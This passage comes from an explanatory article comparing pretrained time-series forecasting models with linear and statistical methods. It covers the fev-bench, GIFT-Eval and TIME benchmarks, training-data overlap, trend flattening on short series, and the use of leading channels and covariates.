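Some processes are much harder to tell apart. If the two weights were 0.5 and 0.6, reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 400 values on average. But mistaking one for the other would hardly matter for the next step, since a forecaster that used 0.55 for both would have a mean squared error less than 0.4% above the noise variance. Such mistakes matter more over long horizons, because a trend that will continue and one that is about to level off can look the same in the window and lead to very different values a year later.

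### What happens when models face many processes

Butera and colleagues tested the argument on at least 200 linear processes of order 2. A separate least-squares fit for each process came close to the lowest possible error with a window of two values, but a single linear model shared by all the processes did not, even with a window of 300.

The separate fits also came close to the lowest possible error with only 300 observations each. This matches the least-squares formula, which gives an excess error of only 0.7% for two weights and 300 examples, so a pretrained model could hardly improve on them. Pretraining should help most when the right rule has many weights relative to the length of the record, or when the record is much shorter than 300 steps.

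Butera and colleagues tested whether real pretrained models identify processes in this way by giving two transformers, Moirai 2 and Timer-XL, the latest 24 hours of a series plus an older stretch that ended two weeks earlier. The four datasets covered traffic, electricity use, temperature and solar radiation. On most of them, lengthening the older stretch reduced the error about as much as lengthening the recent window. The researchers conclude that the models use the extra history to identify the process. But older readings can also help by averaging out noise in the daily profile, as they do for a linear forecaster that only has to predict one process, so the experiment does not separate the two effects.

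In simulations, recurrent networks trained on several families of processes needed longer windows to match networks trained only on the family being tested. The real data showed the same pattern: PatchTST, trained on several hundred series from one domain, matched the pretrained models on unseen series from that domain with a much shorter window. A transformer can therefore do well without pretraining if its dataset contains enough separate series, but the ETT sets and ILI contain too few.

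### Results on the current benchmarks

Researchers now compare pretrained models mainly on three benchmarks. GIFT-Eval has 97 tasks from 23 base datasets in areas such as energy, retail, weather and finance. The fev-bench benchmark has 100 tasks, 46 of which include covariates such as prices or promotions. TIME has 98 tasks from 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, with horizons chosen to suit each application. All three express errors relative to a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last cycle.

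*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful comparison with statistical methods. It calculates a model's skill score by dividing the model's error on each task by the seasonal naive forecast's error, taking the geometric mean of these ratios over all tasks, and subtracting that mean from one. A skill score of 30% means the model's typical error is 30% below the seasonal naive forecast's. The point scores use the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), as Hugging Face did in 2023.

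| Model | Kind | Skill, point forecasts | Skill, quantile forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained transformer | 35.5% | 47.3% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained transformer | 30.2% | 42.2% |
| TiRex | Pretrained recurrent network | 30.0% | 42.6% |
| Toto 1.0 | Pretrained transformer | 28.2% | 40.8% |
| Chronos-Bolt | Pretrained transformer | 26.5% | 38.9% |
| CatBoost | Decision trees trained on each task | 23.7% | 23.0% |
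| TFT | Transformer trained on each task | 20.5% | 32.2% |
| Statistical ensemble | Fitted to each series | 16.4% | 20.7% |

These scores imply that Chronos-2's typical point error is 23% below the statistical ensemble's and 19% below TFT's. Part of its lead comes from covariates, which most of the other pretrained models don't use. Chronos-Bolt gives a fairer estimate of what pretraining adds when a model is given only past values, because it uses no covariates and has no reported overlap with the test data. Its error is 12% below the ensemble's.

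TiRex, a recurrent network with only 35 million parameters, does about as well as the best transformers apart from Chronos-2, so pretraining evidently also helps models without attention. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* reports compatible results on GIFT-Eval, where an ordinary transformer was a strong baseline and the amount of pretraining data was the main influence on accuracy.

Later fev-bench results come close to comparing learning from other series with learning from the target dataset alone. The model card *A Foundation Model for Univariate Time Series Forecasting* lists a skill score of 0.30 for PatchTST trained on each task and 0.41 for the smallest Toto 2.0, a pretrained patch transformer with 4 million parameters. Toto's typical error is 16% lower, although it was not trained on the task. The largest Toto 2.0 scores 0.44, Chronos-2 0.47 and AutoTheta, a statistical method,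 0.05. PatchTST's lead over AutoTheta shows that a transformer without pretraining can also do well on this benchmark, where many tasks contain a large number of series.

Khwaja and colleagues report that Toto 2.0 leads the other pretrained models on both GIFT-Eval and TIME. The table shows average ranks on quantile forecasts, where lower is better. Ranks cannot be compared between the two columns because the leaderboards contain different numbers of models.

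| Model | GIFT-Eval | TIME |
|---|---|---|
| Toto 2.0, 2.5 billion parameters | 20.3 | 3.43 |
| PatchTST-FM-r1 | 23.1 | 5.04 |
| Chronos-2 | 23.5 | 4.03 |

On TIME, the largest Toto model's quantile error was 0.532 times that of the seasonal naive forecast. Google Research announced a newer model, *TimesFM-3*, on 31 August 2026. It forecasts several channels in one pass, and Google Research describes it as significantly more accurate than other models on the major benchmarks.

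None of this directly compares pretrained models with the linear forecasters that beat transformers in 2022. The 21 models in fev-bench include ARIMA and exponential smoothing, which are closely related to those forecasters, but not DLinear or a ridge regression on a long window. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), who built TIME, compared 12 pretrained models only with the seasonal naive forecast. That is a weak baseline, since the statistical ensemble's point error on fev-bench was 16% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's.

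Results from 2025 suggest that a stronger linear baseline could compete with pretrained models. A tuned linear regression beat Chronos Base, an early pretrained model, on GIFT-Eval. A linear output layer combined with principal component analysis, which compresses each window into its main patterns, was also competitive. But pretrained models have improved since Chronos Base. On fev-bench, Chronos-2's point error is 12% lower than that of Chronos-Bolt, a later design than Chronos Base. Qiao and colleagues found that newer versions of each model family consistently beat older ones on data chosen to be new to all of them. The linear regression is a sensible minimum standard for a pretrained model, but beating Chronos Base does not show that it would beat the models of 2026.

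### Whether the models had already seen the data

A zero-shot test is only fair if the test series were not in the training data. This is hard to ensure, because most public forecasting datasets have circulated for years. Meyer and colleagues found that all but 6% of 401 datasets had been used to train at least one of the models they examined. Qiao and colleagues point out that overlap can also be indirect, since the same data may appear under different names and even datasets from separate periods may share information.

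Fev-bench asks contributors to report any overlap between a model's pretraining data and the benchmark's datasets, including the training part of each dataset. Moirai 2.0 had overlap on 28% of the tasks, TimesFM-2.5 on 10%, and Chronos-2 on none. For the affected tasks, Shchur and colleagues replace the model's score with Chronos-Bolt's. The ranking did not change when they instead left out Moirai 2.0 and dropped the ten tasks on which any other model had overlap. These checks still depend on honest and complete reports, and several of the people who developed fev-bench also developed Chronos-2.

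Toto 2.0 is stronger evidence against the objection, because it leads on GIFT-Eval even though its pretraining used no public series. Khwaja's group did choose the model's settings and mix of training data by their results on GIFT-Eval's validation set, but this reveals far less about a dataset than training on it does. Toto 2.0 also leads on TIME, whose datasets are mostly new to forecasting benchmarks. Leakage has probably inflated some scores, but it is unlikely to explain the whole advantage of pretrained models.

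### Records of one or two hundred values

An average over a whole benchmark is weak evidence of how well models forecast short series. TIME includes 114 months of housing inventory and 142 quarters of world prices, but also series with tens of thousands of steps. A fev-bench task may contain thousands of series.

Cherif (2026), in *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win*, compares two small Chronos models with classical methods on 36 series from 19 public datasets and reports results for each dataset separately. Over all the series, Chronos-Bolt-small had an average MASE of 1.187. The best classical method, Theta, which combines a damped trend with exponential smoothing, had 1.337. ETS, a form of exponential smoothing with a trend and a seasonal cycle, had 1.656.

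Six of the datasets are monthly or quarterly records of roughly 120 to 210 values, and they give a very different result.

| Dataset | Seasonal naive | Theta | ETS | Chronos-Bolt-small | Chronos-T5-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline passengers | 1.313 | 0.934 | 0.685 | 0.688 | 0.771 |
| Milk production | 0.933 | 0.676 | 0.458 | 0.744 | 0.715 |
| Australian beer | 1.356 | 1.387 | 1.225 | 1.442 | 1.194 |
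| Ice cream and heaters | 1.789 | 1.573 | 1.719 | 1.797 | 2.126 |
| Woollen yarn | 0.908 | 0.944 | 0.919 | 1.175 | 1.121 |
| Wine sales | 1.208 | 1.155 | 1.204 | 1.443 | 1.314 |

ETS beats Chronos-Bolt-small on all six, though only narrowly on the airline data, and Chronos's average error is 17% higher. On four of the six, Chronos-Bolt-small does worse than repeating last year's values. On the much longer ETT records, Chronos-Bolt-small beats ETS, with errors 14% to 32% lower.

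This fits the mixture argument, because a short window leaves more doubt about which process produced it. A method such as ETS starts with a narrow assumption, a trend plus a yearly cycle, that happens to suit monthly sales and production. But the six records don't confirm this explanation, because five of them also have strong trends, which Cherif considers the real cause. Chronos also lost on wine sales, which have a weaker trend, but it won easily on a series of about 300 gas-furnace readings. Chronos-2 and Toto 2.0 are more accurate than the two models tested and might do better.

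### Trends, cycles and random walks

Cherif's explanation is that Chronos flattens trends. In a simulation with known trends, Cherif divided the slope of each forecast by the true slope, so a perfect forecast would score 1. Chronos-Bolt-small scored 0.80 on straight-line trends and 0.36 on exponential ones, while ETS scored 1.02 and 0.98. When the series had no trend, Chronos was the most accurate method, because ETS tended to extend slopes that were only noise.

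A flattened trend can be a sensible forecast. If similar-looking trends continue four times out of five and stop the fifth time, the forecast with the lowest average squared error has 80% of the slope. A model that has learned from many kinds of series will therefore seem to flatten trends too much on a test in which every trend continues, even though the flattening is appropriate for real series whose trends often end.

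The results on real data support this only in part. On the half of the series with weaker trends, Chronos-Bolt-small had an average error of 0.982, compared with 1.671 for ETS. But much of that gap comes from two datasets on which ETS failed badly, and Theta came closer, at 1.183. On the half with stronger trends, Chronos-Bolt-small averaged 1.393 and ETS 1.641. Cherif calls this a tie because the difference is not statistically significant, but with only 18 series, a 15% difference could easily be real and still not reach significance.

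Most pretrained models in TIME gained more on series with strong trends, but this need not contradict Cherif, because the two benchmarks use different baselines. TIME measures the gain over a seasonal naive forecast, which ignores trends, so even a model that follows only part of a trend will beat it comfortably.

*Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more of these basic abilities with SimpleTimeBench, a set of 28 kinds of artificial series, including straight lines, exponential growth, sine waves, white noise and random walks. Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto forecast many of these well, but all pulled trends and cycles towards the historical average and badly underestimated exponential growth. In SynTSBench, by contrast, DLinear had almost no error on noise-free cycles and exponential growth.

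The failures seem to come more from training than from the architecture's limits. When Ghoroghchian's group trained Chronos-2 further on exponential series, its percentage error on them fell by more than half. Training on all 28 kinds of series at once brought only small gains, which they take as a sign that the architecture cannot learn so many patterns together. That conclusion is premature, since they tested only one model and concede that longer training or another training method might help. Also, 15 of the 28 kinds are mostly unpredictable from their own past, which limits how far the average could improve.

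Khwaja and colleagues concede that classical methods extrapolate simple signals more cleanly. They had Toto 2.0 forecast up to 8,192 steps of a sum of three sine waves with periods of 20, 100 and 500 steps. The smallest version's forecasts soon became flat or noisy, and even the largest version lost some of the pattern by the end. A linear model needs only six fixed weights to continue such a signal exactly if it contains no noise.

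On random walks, pretraining removes most of the disadvantage that transformers showed on Exchange-Rate. Chronos-2's absolute error was 2% above that of repeating the last value, which is the best possible forecast for a random walk. But pretraining cannot make a series predictable if it has no pattern. On exchange rates in Cherif's study, the two Chronos models had errors of 2.85 and 2.90, slightly worse than all four classical methods (2.74 to 2.77).

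### What other series cannot teach

Some useful relationships exist only in the target dataset. SimpleTimeBench tests whether models can use such a relationship by adding a second channel that exactly copies the first but runs some steps ahead, so a model could read the future values directly from it. On random walks, adding this channel reduced Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times the error from repeating the last value.

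Ghoroghchian and colleagues then compared Chronos-2 with a DLinear model of 840 parameters on two real series. One was the flow of the Delaware River, where a gauge 100 miles upstream registers changes about 14 hours earlier. The other was Nvidia's share price, with the future price artificially supplied as the second channel. The table shows each model's MASE.

| | Delaware River, own history | Delaware River, with leading channel | Nvidia, own history | Nvidia, with leading channel |
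|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 8.82 | 6.69 | 11.29 | 4.29 |
| Chronos-2 | 7.16 | 6.74 | 10.56 | 9.90 |

Chronos-2 was more accurate on both series when the models had only the series' own history, even though DLinear had trained on the data and Chronos-2 had not. When the models also had the leading channel, DLinear matched Chronos-2 on the river and was far more accurate on the share price. A linear model can learn from a modest record that one gauge leads another by 14 hours, because the relationship is a fixed weight on a fixed lag. Chronos-2 has to infer the relationship from the input window, and apparently seldom does. Further training on series with leading channels reduced its error by 17% to 24%, so the architecture can make some use of them.

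The river result is more relevant, because forecasters don't have access to the next day's share price. It is effectively a tie, and two series are too few for a general conclusion, but the results on GIFT-Eval look similar. Using the other channels reduced Chronos-2's error from 0.81 to 0.77 and left Moirai's unchanged at 0.93. Ghoroghchian's group acknowledges that the channels in GIFT-Eval may contain little that helps.

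Chronos-2 makes better use of covariates in fev-bench, where adding them raised its quantile skill score from 40.9% to 47.0% on 42 tasks. Many of those covariates, such as planned promotions, are known in advance for the whole horizon, so the model does not have to estimate a delay between channels.

Outside information may matter most when the record is very short. If several processes fit the window equally well, pretraining can supply only how common each one is, on average, in other data. Christoph Bergmeir, whose 2024 critique of forecasting foundation models Qiao and colleagues cite, argued that such models need inputs besides the series itself and more rigorous evaluation. Butera and colleagues suggest using descriptions of the series to help identify the process. If a description identified the series as ice cream sales, for instance, a model could forecast a summer peak from less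 than a full year of data.
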